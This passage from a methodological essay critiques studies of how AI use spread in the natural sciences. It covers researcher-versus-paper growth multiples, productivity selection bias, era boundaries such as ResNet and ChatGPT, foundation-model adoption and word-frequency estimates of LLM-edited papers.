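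Another reason could be that AI papers aren't spread evenly across researchers. Suppose a tenth of researchers, the specialists, write all the AI papers. In 2025, 15% of their papers use AI, which gives the same 1.5% overall. Nearly all the specialists then have at least one AI paper from the past ten years, so 9.6% of all researchers have used AI. That share has grown by a factor of about 160, just over twice the multiple for papers. An even spread gives almost six times the multiple for papers. The real spread is presumably somewhere in between, since some geologists train neural networks as their main work and others try one only once.

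An even spread still can't produce geology's ratio of 12.7 in this example. Each person has 30 papers on record in 2025 and three in 1980, so the researcher multiple can be at most about ten times the paper multiple. But the published series is monthly. If its first value is for January 1980, most people have one paper on record at that point, and the ratio could in principle approach 30. Longer careers would raise the limit further.

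### Longer author lists and co-authors who didn't use the AI

Author lists have grown across science, which raises the share of researchers using AI even if researchers and papers are equally numerous. If the same people write the same papers but put twice as many names on each, every person appears on twice as many papers. This doubles k in the formula, and a researcher's chance of having an AI paper also doubles, as long as that chance is small.

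A rise in the number of papers per researcher could widen the gap whether the series counts current users or everyone who has ever used AI, so it is an alternative explanation to the build-up of past users. But it is too weak to explain the gap alone. To explain the gap in geology, the average researcher would have had to go from three papers a year to 38. A doubling or tripling is more believable, and would leave most of the gap unexplained.

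Longer author lists also include more co-authors who never used the AI themselves but still count as AI users. This affects the size of the researcher share far more than its growth. If such co-authors were as common in 1980 as in 2025, they inflate the share in both years by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between the two years unchanged. They would speed up growth only if AI papers had gained passive co-authors faster than other papers gained authors.

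Large collaborations may partly explain why physics has the highest researcher multiple. The largest in particle physics list about 3,000 authors on each paper, so one abstract that mentions a neural network can cause all of them to be counted as AI users. No collaboration was close to that size in 1980. The effect depends on how many such papers the classifier flags.

Hao and colleagues find that AI papers have on average 1.33 fewer authors than other papers, a difference of 19%. On its own, this would tend to make the share of researchers using AI grow more slowly than the share of papers.

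| Average number of authors | Papers without AI | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 |
| Total | 6.90 | 5.57 |

"Junior" researchers are those who have not yet led a project, and Hao and colleagues treat the last author of a paper as its leader. AI papers have smaller teams, so each adds about a fifth fewer people to the count of AI users than it would with an average-sized team. This lowers the share of researchers using AI, but it affects the growth of that share only if the difference in team size has changed since 1980.

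The preprint found a similar difference of 1.50 authors. But Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, associate AI use with larger teams. The findings may differ partly because the studies compare different sets of papers. A computational chemist can do much of a project alone, with or without AI, while a clinical trial needs many people. If AI papers are more common in computational subfields, they will have fewer authors on average even if AI has no effect on team size. Separating the effect of AI from that of subfield would require comparing AI papers with others on closely related topics from the same years.

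### Specialists, mistaken identities and false alarms

A machine-learning specialist who joins twenty projects counts as one AI user, which by itself makes the number of AI users grow more slowly than the number of AI papers. But the specialist's co-authors also count as AI users. If each project has four new co-authors, the twenty papers produce 81 AI users, 80 of whom may have supplied only data or expertise in their own field. A small group of specialists can therefore spread AI papers quite evenly across a discipline, which brings it closer to the example with an even spread.

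The series also depends on matching papers to the right researchers. OpenAlex uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether two author records refer to the same person, based on details such as institutions, co-authors and citations. It then groups the papers with the help of ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent identifiers. Tracking millions of people requires a method like this, but some mistakes are inevitable because names are a poor guide to identity.

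Merging two people into one author record gives that record more papers and a higher chance of including AI. In an extreme case, ten researchers with the same name and 30 papers each become one author with 300 papers. If 1.5% of papers use AI, that author has a 99% chance of counting as an AI user, while each of the ten researchers would have had a 36% chance. Splitting one person into several records gives each record fewer papers and a lower chance of including AI. Both errors matter more in recent years than in 1980, when nobody has a long history on record. Merged records would therefore raise the growth multiple and split records would lower it, but it isn't known which effect is larger.

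Mistakes by the classifier build up in a similar way. The expert check suggests that it might wrongly flag about 0.17% of papers that don't use AI. That error rate hardly matters for a single paper, but a researcher with 30 such papers would have a 5% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged, and would then be permanently counted as an AI user. On a chart that reaches 15%, 5 percentage points would be a large part of the recent level. The true error rate could be much lower, but it affects the share of researchers who have ever used AI far more than the share of papers.

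### Do researchers who use AI publish more?

Hao and colleagues report that researchers who use AI publish 3.02 times more papers a year than those who don't, and receive 4.84 times more citations. The University of Chicago's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities* gives the first figure as "3.02 times as many papers", not 4.02 times. The study's preprint reported only 67% more papers. Because the result changed so much between versions, it probably depends heavily on which papers and people are included.

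Some of the difference comes from how researchers are labeled as AI users. If the label applies to anyone who has ever published an AI paper, people who publish a lot have more chances to receive it, even if AI doesn't make them more productive.

Suppose that nine out of ten researchers publish one paper a year and the tenth publishes ten. Each paper has a 1.5% chance of using AI, and AI has no effect on how much anyone publishes. After ten years, 14% of the slower researchers have at least one AI paper, compared with 78% of the faster ones. Those labelled as AI users publish an average of 4.4 papers a year, and the others 1.25. This 3.5-fold difference is larger than the one in the study, even though AI did not raise anyone's output. If only 0.1% of papers used AI, the ratio would still be about 3.1.

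The example assumes very uneven output, and the ratio is smaller when output is more even. If half the researchers publish one paper a year and half publish five, the AI users publish 1.7 times as many papers. So the label may not explain the whole difference, but a ratio of three is not good evidence that AI makes scientists more productive.

The same problem affects the comparison of junior scientists' careers. Hao and colleagues put the probability that a junior AI user goes on to lead a project at 45.00%, which they describe as 13.64% higher than for other juniors. But a doctoral student who stays in science and writes thirty papers has fifteen times as many chances to be on an AI paper as one who leaves after two. The group not counted as AI users will therefore include more of those who left early. The statistical evidence is also weak, because Hao and colleagues report only p < 0.2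 for four of the six disciplines, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

They address the productivity problem in two ways. The first is to look only at researchers who published without interruption. Among 1,495,265 people with papers in at least five consecutive years, AI users published 2.40 times as many papers a year and received 3.88 times as many citations. Among 525,716 people with at least ten consecutive years, the ratios were 2.41 and 4.31. This restriction removes occasional authors, who are less likely to be labelled as AI users, and the difference in output shrinks as expected. But people who publish every year may write one paper a year or twenty, so the most prolific still have the most chances to be labelled as AI users.

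These two groups are reported as 52.30% and 18.39% of all the researchers in the data, which implies a total of about 2.86 million people. That is only a little more than half of the 5,377,346 in the main comparison, but it matches the 2,858,901 careers that remain in the study when two years without a paper count as leaving science. If the percentages are based on those careers, the check covers mostly people who have stopped publishing and leaves out many of today's AI users.

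### Comparing researchers with similar early careers

Hao and colleagues' other reply, a matched comparison, is better suited to the question. They matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts in their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations a year. In a separate match on early output, the AI users published 9.61% more papers in year ten. The pattern was similar for 9,837 scientists who first used AI in their fifth year.

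AI itself may contribute to the advantage, as Hao and colleagues conclude, but matching removes most of the difference. A ratio of 3.02 means 202% more papers, and only about a twentieth of that gap remains after matching. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one averages over careers and the other covers a single year. Even so, most of the original gap seems to reflect which researchers use AI and which are labelled as users.

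The remaining 9.61% could also be too high, because the comparison group contains only people who never used AI, including after the third year. Researchers whose output rose sharply in year six, for example, had more chances to publish an AI paper, and those who did were excluded from the group. The researchers who remain are therefore somewhat less productive than a fair sample would be.

For example, suppose that all researchers publish at the same rate for three years, after which half publish two papers a year and half publish six, whether or not they use AI. Those who used AI in year three then average four papers a year. In the comparison group, each later paper has a 1.5% chance of using AI, which removes its author from the group. By year ten, 81% of the slower researchers are still in the group but only 53% of the faster ones, so the group averages 3.58 papers a year. The AI users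 appear to publish 12% more, although AI had no effect on their output. With a chance of 0.75% per paper, which is more realistic for careers that began before AI was common, they appear to publish 5.5% more.

Another reason for caution is that two people with the same early output can differ in programming skills, funding or laboratory size, which might affect both whether they use AI and how successful they are later. There are also fewer than one fifth as many matched researchers as AI users, which is odd because non-users are far more numerous in the literature. Strict matching criteria could explain this, but such a small group may not be typical of non-users.

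The average would understate the benefit to people who use AI regularly if many of the 11,019 were passive co-authors on a single AI paper or had a paper the classifier wrongly flagged. A better comparison group would include everyone who had not used AI by the third year, whether or not they did so later. Some members would benefit from AI, which would narrow the gap, but nobody would leave the group because of their later success.

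## What marks off the machine learning and deep learning eras?

Hao and colleagues split the period since 1980 into three eras because a growth multiple compares only the first and last points of a series, and so can't show whether AI spread steadily or in bursts. They find that both the share of papers using AI and the share of researchers using it grew faster in each era than in the one before. They dated each era by a milestone in the history of AI and did not search the adoption data for the points at which growth changed, so the evidence that growth sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it did so on those dates.

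| Era | Years | Milestone | Months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1980–2014 | Backpropagation, in the 1980s | 420 |
| Deep learning | 2015–2022 | ResNet, in 2015 | 96 |
| Large language models | 2023 onwards | ChatGPT, at the end of 2022 | 27 |

### The three milestones

Backpropagation is a way to train a neural network with several layers. After the network answers a training example, the algorithm works backwards from the error in the last layer, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For this milestone, Hao and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, which made the method widely known, and a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, who used it to train a network that read handwritten zip codes. Both came well after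 1980, which is also the first year of the database search.

Before ResNet, adding layers beyond a certain depth made a network worse, even on the examples it had trained on. The Microsoft researchers who built ResNet solved this by adding shortcuts that carry the input of a small group of layers around the group and add it to the output. The layers then only have to learn a correction to their input, and if no correction helps, they can learn to add almost nothing. The researchers trained a version with 152 layers.

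The paper introducing ResNet appeared in December 2015, so hardly any science published that year can have used ResNet. Hao and colleagues define the deep learning era as starting in 2015, but in their charts and tables of methods they put 2015 in the machine learning era and start deep learning in 2016. The later date fits their reasoning better. Starting in 2016 barely affects a trend fitted over 35 years, but it shortens the deep learning era by an eighth.

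Unlike the earlier eras, the third begins with a product, ChatGPT, rather than a technical invention. If it began with the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, it would start in 2017, about five years earlier.

### How fast did AI use grow in each era?

For each era, Hao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly shares, which run for 543 months, or from January 1980 to March 2025. An exponential curve assumes that the share grows by the same percentage every month:

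share after t months = starting share × (1 + g)^t

where g is the monthly growth rate. Taking logarithms gives

log(share) = log(starting share) + t × log(1 + g)

which is a straight line. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore takes up as much height as a rise from 1% to 2%, and a steeper line means faster growth. In all six disciplines the line gets steeper from each era to the next, for papers and for researchers.

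Hao and colleagues plot the fitted rates for each era but don't give the numbers. The growth multiples give an average rate for the whole period. At a monthly growth rate g, the share grows by (1 + g)^12 − 1 a year and doubles every log(2) / log(1 + g) months.

| Share of | Discipline | Growth multiple | Monthly growth | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Geology (lowest) | 10.70 | 0.44% | 5.4% | 13.2 years |
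| Papers | Biology (highest) | 51.89 | 0.73% | 9.1% | 7.9 years |
| Researchers | Geology (lowest) | 135.46 | 0.91% | 11.5% | 6.4 years |
| Researchers | Physics (highest) | 362.16 | 1.09% | 13.9% | 5.3 years |

Growth must have been slower than these averages in the machine learning era and faster afterwards. Because the first era covers more than three quarters of the period, a slightly lower growth rate in it would require a much higher rate later to reach the same total. If the share of geology papers using AI had grown by 4% a year until the end of 2014, it would have needed to grow by about 10% a year from then on to reach 10.70 times its starting level. With 3% a year in the first era, it would have needed about 14%.

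Duede and colleagues found a similar average growth rate with a different method. The share of AI-engaged papers in their 20 fields rose by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022, which is about 7.4% a year, or a doubling every 9.7 years. Their count includes papers that only mention AI, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

### Expert systems in the machine learning era

The most common AI method of the 1980s was the expert system, which used rules from specialists instead of learning from data. The rules were in if-then form and kept in a knowledge base, separate from the program that applied them. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections, had several hundred rules. Under one of them, an organism was probably a streptococcus if it was round, grew in chains and kept a certain dye. This rule had a certainty of 0.7,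 and the program combined such numbers when several rules pointed to the same organism.

To improve MYCIN, someone had to interview physicians and write more rules. A machine-learning program would instead have looked for patterns in the records of past patients. Rules didn't require a large collection of digital records, which few hospitals had at the time, and they let a physician read the reasoning behind a diagnosis. But specialists often can't put what they know into rules, and a large set of rules is hard to keep consistent.

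Expert systems and knowledge bases were still among the four methods that Hao and colleagues found most often in abstracts from 1991 to 2000, so "machine learning era" is a poor name for at least the first decade. Duede and colleagues leave out the early years, starting in 1985 because AI research was then moving from explicit rules towards early neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems.

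The label also affects how the growth figures are interpreted. If the use of expert systems fell while machine learning spread, the total would have grown more slowly than machine learning did. Part of the later acceleration could then have come from expert systems no longer holding down the total. Separate counts of the two technologies would settle this, but the published rankings don't include counts.

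Some AI programs also continued to use rules. Hao and colleagues' examples of deep learning papers include *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, by Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller (2018). Their program plans how to make a molecule by applying rules about chemical reactions, as an expert system might. But software extracted the rules from published reactions, and neural networks learned which ones to try.

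### From neural networks to support vector machines and back

To rank the methods, Hao and colleagues extracted phrases from the abstracts of the papers they had identified and counted those that name an AI technique. These are the top three in all six disciplines together:

| Period | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Expert systems | Artificial neural networks | Knowledge bases |
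| 1991–2000 | Artificial neural networks | Principal component analysis | Expert systems |
| 2001–2005 | Artificial neural networks | Support vector machines | Principal component analysis |
| 2006–2010 | Support vector machines | Artificial neural networks | Principal component analysis |
| 2011–2015 | Support vector machines | Artificial neural networks | Principal component analysis |
| 2016–2020 | Convolutional neural networks | Support vector machines | Random forests |
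| 2021–2022 | Convolutional neural networks | Support vector machines | Random forests |

A support vector machine sorts examples into two groups, such as healthy and cancerous tissue samples. It places a boundary between the groups, as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. These nearest examples, called support vectors, alone determine where the boundary goes. A mathematical shortcut called the kernel allows the boundary to be curved. The method can work well with a hundred samples and thousands of measurements per sample, which is common in genetics. With so few samples, a large neural network would easily memorise them instead of learning a general pattern.

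A convolutional neural network suits images because it slides a small grid of weights across the picture, using the same weights at every position. A grid that responds to an edge in one corner therefore responds to it everywhere. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. LeCun's zip-code reader of 1989 already worked this way, so the leading method of the deep learning era appears in one of the two papers that Hao and colleagues cite for the start of the machine learning era. The main changes by the 2010s were greater supplies of labelled images and of graphics processors fast enough to train large networks on them.

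The change around 2016 was less abrupt than the table suggests. "Artificial neural network" drops from second place to outside the top ten, but three kinds of neural network enter the list: convolutional networks, generative adversarial networks (which produce realistic synthetic data) and long short-term memory networks (which process sequences). Authors were partly replacing a general name with more specific ones. Neural networks of some kind hold first or second place in every period.

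Most of the older methods also stayed in use. The top ten for 2016 to 2020 includes five conventional methods (support vector machines, random forests, principal component analysis, decision trees and linear discriminant analysis) and only those three kinds of deep network. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, entered the list in the deep learning era, although they aren't deep learning. Support vector machines still ranked second in 2025. The main exception is expert systems, which dropped out of the overall top ten after 2000.

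Ranks don't show how far apart two methods are. Support vector machines could have kept second place even if the number of papers using them fell to a small fraction of the number using convolutional networks. Authors often compare a new network with an older method and name both in the abstract, so some of the papers that mention support vector machines probably use them only as a benchmark.

### Did growth speed up in 2015?

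Castro-Torres and colleagues also report exponential growth in AI use across the sciences after 2015, and Gao and Wang report especially rapid growth from 2015 until their data ended in 2019. Duede and colleagues find that growth was already rapid before the release of ChatGPT, so large language models can't be the only cause of the speed-up.

These findings are not fully independent of one another. OpenAlex, the database behind two of the studies, took over the records that Gao and Wang had used. Hao and colleagues also cite Gao and Wang, so they may have known about the rapid growth since 2015 when they chose their dates.

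Steady exponential growth can also look like a sudden take-off. Suppose the share of papers using AI starts at 0.04% in 1980 and grows by 9% every year. It reaches 0.82% in 2015 and 1.93% in 2025. On a chart with a linear scale, the line climbs further in the last ten years than in the previous 35, although the growth rate never changed. "Exponential growth after 2015" is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anything happened in 2015. Hao and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, which avoids this illusion.

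Steeper lines in successive eras don't show that the boundaries are in the right place, even on a logarithmic scale, because any curve that bends steadily upwards will produce them wherever it is divided. If the growth rate rose evenly from 2% a year in 1980 to 16% in 2025, it would average about 7%, 14% and 16% in the three eras. Dividing the same curve at arbitrary years, 2000 and 2010, would also give rising averages of about 5%, 10% and 14%.

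Classifier errors could create some of the acceleration. Suppose the true share starts at 0.01% in 1980 and grows by a steady 12% a year, and the classifier also wrongly flags 0.03% of papers every year. These errors would make up three quarters of the count at the start and almost none at the end, so measured growth would speed up even though true growth stayed constant.

| Era | True yearly growth | Yearly growth in the count |
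|---|---|---|
| 1980–2014 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 2015–2022 | 12% | 11.5% |
| 2023 to March 2025 | 12% | 11.7% |

The count of AI papers grows faster in each era even though AI use doesn't. This effect would be weaker if the classifier made fewer false alarms in the early years, which is likely. It mostly affects the comparison between the first two eras. The later lines would also be steeper if researchers have become more likely to mention AI methods in their abstracts.

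In the researcher series, the build-up of past users probably has the opposite effect, making growth in the first era look too fast. Hao and colleagues still find that the share of researchers using AI grew faster in the later eras. Growth therefore probably did accelerate after the mid-2010s, especially as other studies describe the same pattern. It is much less certain whether the acceleration began in 2013, 2015 or 2017.

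Some evidence suggests that the eras also differ in more than speed. Hao and colleagues measured how often the titles and abstracts in each topic contain words such as "data" and "dataset", and compared this with the topic's share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 in the machine learning era, 0.36 in the deep learning era and 0.43 afterwards. This rise is consistent with deep networks needing more data than older methods. But AI papers often use these words, so the correlation could also have risen because there were more AI papers.

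### AlexNet, the transformer and the delay before publication

Many histories of AI date the rise of deep learning to 2012 instead of 2015. That year, an eight-layer convolutional network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest. Its five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet's win persuaded many computer scientists that large networks trained on graphics processors could beat features designed by hand.

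AlexNet fits a rise in 2015 better than ResNet does. A biologist who reads about a new kind of network still has to collect and label data, learn the software, run the study and get the paper through peer review. This can easily take two or three years. Papers published in 2015 mostly reflect decisions from 2012 to 2014, before ResNet existed. If ResNet had started the acceleration, the acceleration should appear in the data around 2017 or 2018.

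AlphaFold is a well-known example of the delay. Its first version used a very deep network with ResNet's shortcuts. It won a protein-prediction contest in December 2018, three years after the ResNet paper, and the journal article followed in January 2020. The second version relied on attention, the transformer's central calculation, and its journal article appeared in 2021, four years after the transformer paper. Most laboratories would probably have taken longer than DeepMind, the AI company that built both versions.

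For most methods, the delay before they became common in the natural sciences was longer still:

| Method | Introduced | First in the overall top ten | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 1989 | 2016–2020 | 27–31 years |
| Support vector machine | 1995 | 2001–2005 | 6–10 years |
| Long short-term memory network | 1997 | 2016–2020 | 19–23 years |
| Random forest | 2001 | 2016–2020 | 15–19 years |
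| Generative adversarial network | 2014 | 2016–2020 | 2–6 years |
| Graph convolutional network | 2016 | 2021–2022 | 5–6 years |

The two newest methods spread fastest, perhaps because researchers could by then download working code on the day a paper appeared. But the table can't include methods that had not become common by 2022, so the recent delays look shorter than they would in a complete list. The delays vary so much that a method's invention date is a poor guide to when scientists began using it.

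The transformer makes more sense as the technical origin of the large language model era than as the start of the deep learning era, because convolutional networks were already spreading by 2017, when it was introduced. Hao and colleagues find that growth stayed on its earlier trend for some time after ChatGPT's release before speeding up, and they attribute this delay partly to peer review. They didn't allow for a similar delay after ResNet.

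Free software could also explain any faster growth in the years after the ResNet paper. Google released TensorFlow, a toolkit for building neural networks, in November 2015, a month before that paper. Attributing the growth to ResNet would require ruling out that it happened because networks had become easier to train.

### What would a proper test look like?

The Chow test is a simple way to check for a break at a chosen date. It compares a single straight line through the logarithms of the monthly shares with separate lines before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is used to judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. It is valid only if the date was chosen without looking at the data.

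If the date is unknown, the program can try every month except those near the ends and keep the one that improves the fit most. Searching hundreds of months makes it more likely that a large break will appear by chance, so the threshold for the result must be higher, typically about twice as high when both the level and the slope may change. The test should also give a range of plausible dates. A range from 2014 to 2016 would be good support for the boundary that Hao and colleagues chose, whereas one from 2010 to 2018 would be too wide to distinguish between AlexNet, ResNet and the transformer as the boundary.

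Geology is the smallest of the six disciplines, and it produced far fewer papers in the early 1980s than it does now. If 1,000 came out in a month and 0.05% of them used AI, one would expect one AI paper every two months. A month without any has a share of zero, which has no logarithm, so a test should model the number of AI papers directly. It should also account for the similarity between neighbouring months, because treating all 543 months as independent observations would make the result look more certain than it is.

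A test for a break should also require it to fit the data better than a smooth curve that bends upwards, since both can fit better than a straight line. Comparing AI with another technology would help to rule out changes in the database as the cause. Nanotechnology is one candidate, because Hao and colleagues already tracked it through papers with "nano" in the title to compare its citations with those of AI. If nanotechnology papers showed a break in the same month as AI papers, a change in OpenAlex's coverage would be a more likely cause than ResNet.

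One could test whether deep learning caused the acceleration by splitting the AI papers by method. If only papers that name a deep network sped up around 2015, deep learning would be the obvious explanation. If papers that name random forests and support vector machines sped up too, the cause was probably broader, such as cheaper computing, more data or the growing appeal of the label "machine learning".

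Hao and colleagues report a Cochran-Armitage test, which checks whether a share rises or falls over time. Its Z-scores for papers run from 348.60 in geology to 1,388.70 in biology, where a score above about 2 normally counts as significant. Scores that high leave no real doubt that the measured share rose, but steady growth since 1980 could also have produced them. They don't report a test of whether growth changed between eras, and it isn't clear whether anyone else has run one.

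## What changed after ChatGPT, and how much AI use do papers leave out?

Since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, scientists have used LLMs in two ways. Some use an LLM as a research method and say so in the paper, but such papers are still a small minority in the natural sciences. Many more use LLMs to edit text, write code or search the literature. Very few papers mention this second kind of use, so counts of AI papers based on abstracts miss nearly all of it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 contain some LLM-assisted text.

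### LLMs as a research method

The large language model era covers only 27 months of the data that Hao and colleagues analysed, and 4.8 million of their 41.3 million papers. If a typical project takes 15 months from first idea to publication, more than half of the era's papers began before ChatGPT existed, so it is not surprising that growth took a while to speed up after its release.

Among the AI methods named in abstracts, LLMs ranked sixth in 2023, fourth in 2024 and third in early 2025, still behind convolutional neural networks and support vector machines. The ranks differ widely between disciplines.

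| Rank of LLMs among named AI methods | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medicine | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Biology | Not listed | 3 | 3 |
| Chemistry | Not listed | Not listed | 6 |
| Geology | Not listed | Not listed | 6 |
| Physics | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| All six | 6 | 4 | 3 |

An abstract can name an LLM because the researchers studied it rather than used it as a tool. In 2023, for example, Aidan Gilson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on questions from the US medical licensing exams. A study like this needs no laboratory or patients and can be published within months, which may be why LLMs ranked so high in medicine as early as 2023.

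Some language models also have little to do with ChatGPT. To show that their classifier works on recent papers, Hao and colleagues use a 2023 paper in which Zeming Lin and colleagues predicted protein structures with a language model trained on protein sequences instead of English text. The rise of LLMs in the rankings therefore can't all be due to scientists using chatbots for research.

### Foundation models

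LLMs are the best-known foundation models (large models that others can reuse), but some are built for images or proteins. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, a November 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures how often scientists use foundation models.

The MIT team listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cite them. The team used an LLM to classify 1.4 million in-text citations from these papers, each with three sentences of context, by whether the researchers had used the cited model, customised it or only mentioned it. Counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated adoption by 160% over the last five years of the data.

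Checked against hand-labelled citations, the LLM misclassified 4.6% of mere mentions as use. If these errors were independent, a paper that mentions foundation models ten times but never uses one would have a 38% chance of being counted as using one. The MIT team therefore estimated the number of false positives and subtracted them. The team could read only open-access papers, so it gave some of them extra weight to represent papers behind paywalls.

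They found that the share of publications using or customising a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 50% a year. It is much faster than the growth of AI use as a whole, but foundation models were new and started from almost nothing. Linguistics (38%) and computer science (19%) are far ahead of the natural sciences:

| Field | Share of papers in 2024 | Average age of the models | Most used model |
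|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.7% | 4.0 years | AlphaFold 2 (41% of adoptions) |
| Medicine | 1.0% | 5.4 years | ResNet-152 (14%) |
| Chemistry | 0.9% | 3.3 years | AlphaFold 2 (56%) |
| Materials science | 0.6% | 5.8 years | ResNet-152 (13%) |
| Physics | 0.5% | 6.0 years | ResNet-152 (16%) |

The last two columns cover papers from 2019 to 2024. The team left geology out of its detailed results because too few geology papers were available to read.

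In 2024, 1.5% of papers adopted a foundation model. Image models accounted for nearly half of these adoptions and language models for 29%. Roughly 0.4% of papers therefore used a language model, including papers in linguistics and computer science. Many of these used BERT, which dates from 2018.

The main evidence for the title's claim that science is falling behind is model size. In 2015, the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times as large as the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one. Nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted that year had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while nearly three quarters of new models had more.

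This shows that scientists use small, old models, but not that larger ones would serve them better. A chemist who needs a protein structure has good reason to choose AlphaFold 2 over a language model a thousand times its size. A ResNet from 2015 may be good enough to tell two kinds of cell apart, and it runs on a cheap computer. The MIT team also found that papers using larger models get more citations and appear in journals with higher impact factors. But laboratories that can afford large models probably have other advantages, which could help explain these results.

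The method is also especially likely to miss chatbots. It detects a model only if the paper cites the publication that introduced it, and many researchers who use ChatGPT just mention it by name. The 0.4% figure is therefore probably too low, though it would have to be several times too low to change the overall conclusion.

The natural sciences haven't led the rapid spread of generative AI since 2022. According to Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026), *Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2025) found growth in all disciplines, but especially in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts. Many researchers in these fields study how AI affects society, so part of this growth comes from papers about generative AI.

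There is less evidence for the period after early 2025. Jedlička, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the number of AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. This suggests the growth continued, but it doesn't show how much of it came from LLMs.

### How word frequencies reveal edited text

LLMs use some words much more often than people do, so their influence is visible across thousands of papers, even though it is hard to tell whether a chatbot edited a particular abstract. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of papers in Dimensions, a large database covering all disciplines. The share of papers containing "additionally" never grew by more than 9% in a year between 2016 and 2022, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The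 words "red", "blue" and "yellow" showed no similar jump, so a change in the database probably doesn't explain the increase.

Turning a jump like this into a share of papers takes a little algebra. If a share b of papers had help from an LLM, then

observed frequency = (1 − b) × human frequency + b × LLM frequency

where each frequency is the share of texts that contain the word. Solving for b gives

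b = (observed − human) / (LLM − human)

The observed frequency is easy to count, and the trend before ChatGPT gives an estimate of the human frequency. The LLM frequency is difficult to estimate because nobody knows which papers an LLM helped to write.

One solution is to have an LLM produce scientific text and count the words in it. Liang and colleagues did this. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach, with GPT-3.5 rewriting abstracts from before 2023. The result depends on the LLM and its instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two groups using this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 18% and 35%.

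The alternative is to calculate the smallest share that could explain the data. In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", and the earlier trend predicted 33%. If every LLM-assisted abstract contained it, the share of LLM-assisted abstracts, b, would be (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%. If only some of them did, b would be larger, so at least 25% of the abstracts had help from an LLM.

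Kobak and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version that only subtracts the expected frequency from the observed one, which gives 17% for "these". Their often-quoted figure of about 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 is therefore a minimum, and the true share could be much higher.

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that earlier study, get closer to the true share by using many words at once. They choose a group from 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT, and count the papers that contain at least one word in the group. If the group is large enough, nearly every LLM-assisted text will contain one of its words, so the assumption that the LLM frequency is 1 is almost correct and the minimum is close to the true share. But if the group is too large, nearly every human-written text will contain one too, which makes the estimate unstable. They try groups of different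 sizes, discard the unstable estimates and keep the highest one that remains.

### How much scientific text have LLMs edited?

| Study | Texts | Period | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science preprints | September 2024 | About 22% |
| Liang and colleagues | Papers in Nature's family of journals | September 2024 | About 9% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
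| Gray | Full papers, all disciplines | 2024 | At least 12% |
| Siler | Full papers from four publishers | 2025 | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2024 | 52% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2025 | 77% |

The rows for Kyle Siler's 2026 study and Nature's journals come from a comparison by Holzwarth and colleagues. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their methods and dates. The two figures marked "at least" are minimums, and Liang and colleagues estimate the share of content that LLMs modified, which can be far lower than the share of papers with any modified content.

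Differences within a single study are more informative. The study by Liang and colleagues, also a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), found the highest level and fastest growth in computer science, and lower levels in mathematics. Its estimates were also higher for shorter papers, papers in crowded research areas and papers whose first authors often post preprints.

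In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) compared broader areas using 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. AI-written text increased faster in the physical sciences than in the life, health or social sciences. But their physical sciences category includes computer science, mathematics and engineering, so the result may not apply to physics or chemistry.

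For biomedicine, Holzwarth and colleagues could compare the parts of a paper because they had the full text of 1.19 million open-access papers published since 2017. Long sections give an LLM more room to leave traces, so they also compared random passages of 255 words:

| December 2025 | Whole section | 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
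| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The 89% includes papers with LLM help in only one part. A randomly chosen passage had a 40% chance of showing LLM help. Use was lowest in methods passages, perhaps because they contain many fixed phrases and exact quantities that authors don't want a chatbot to alter.

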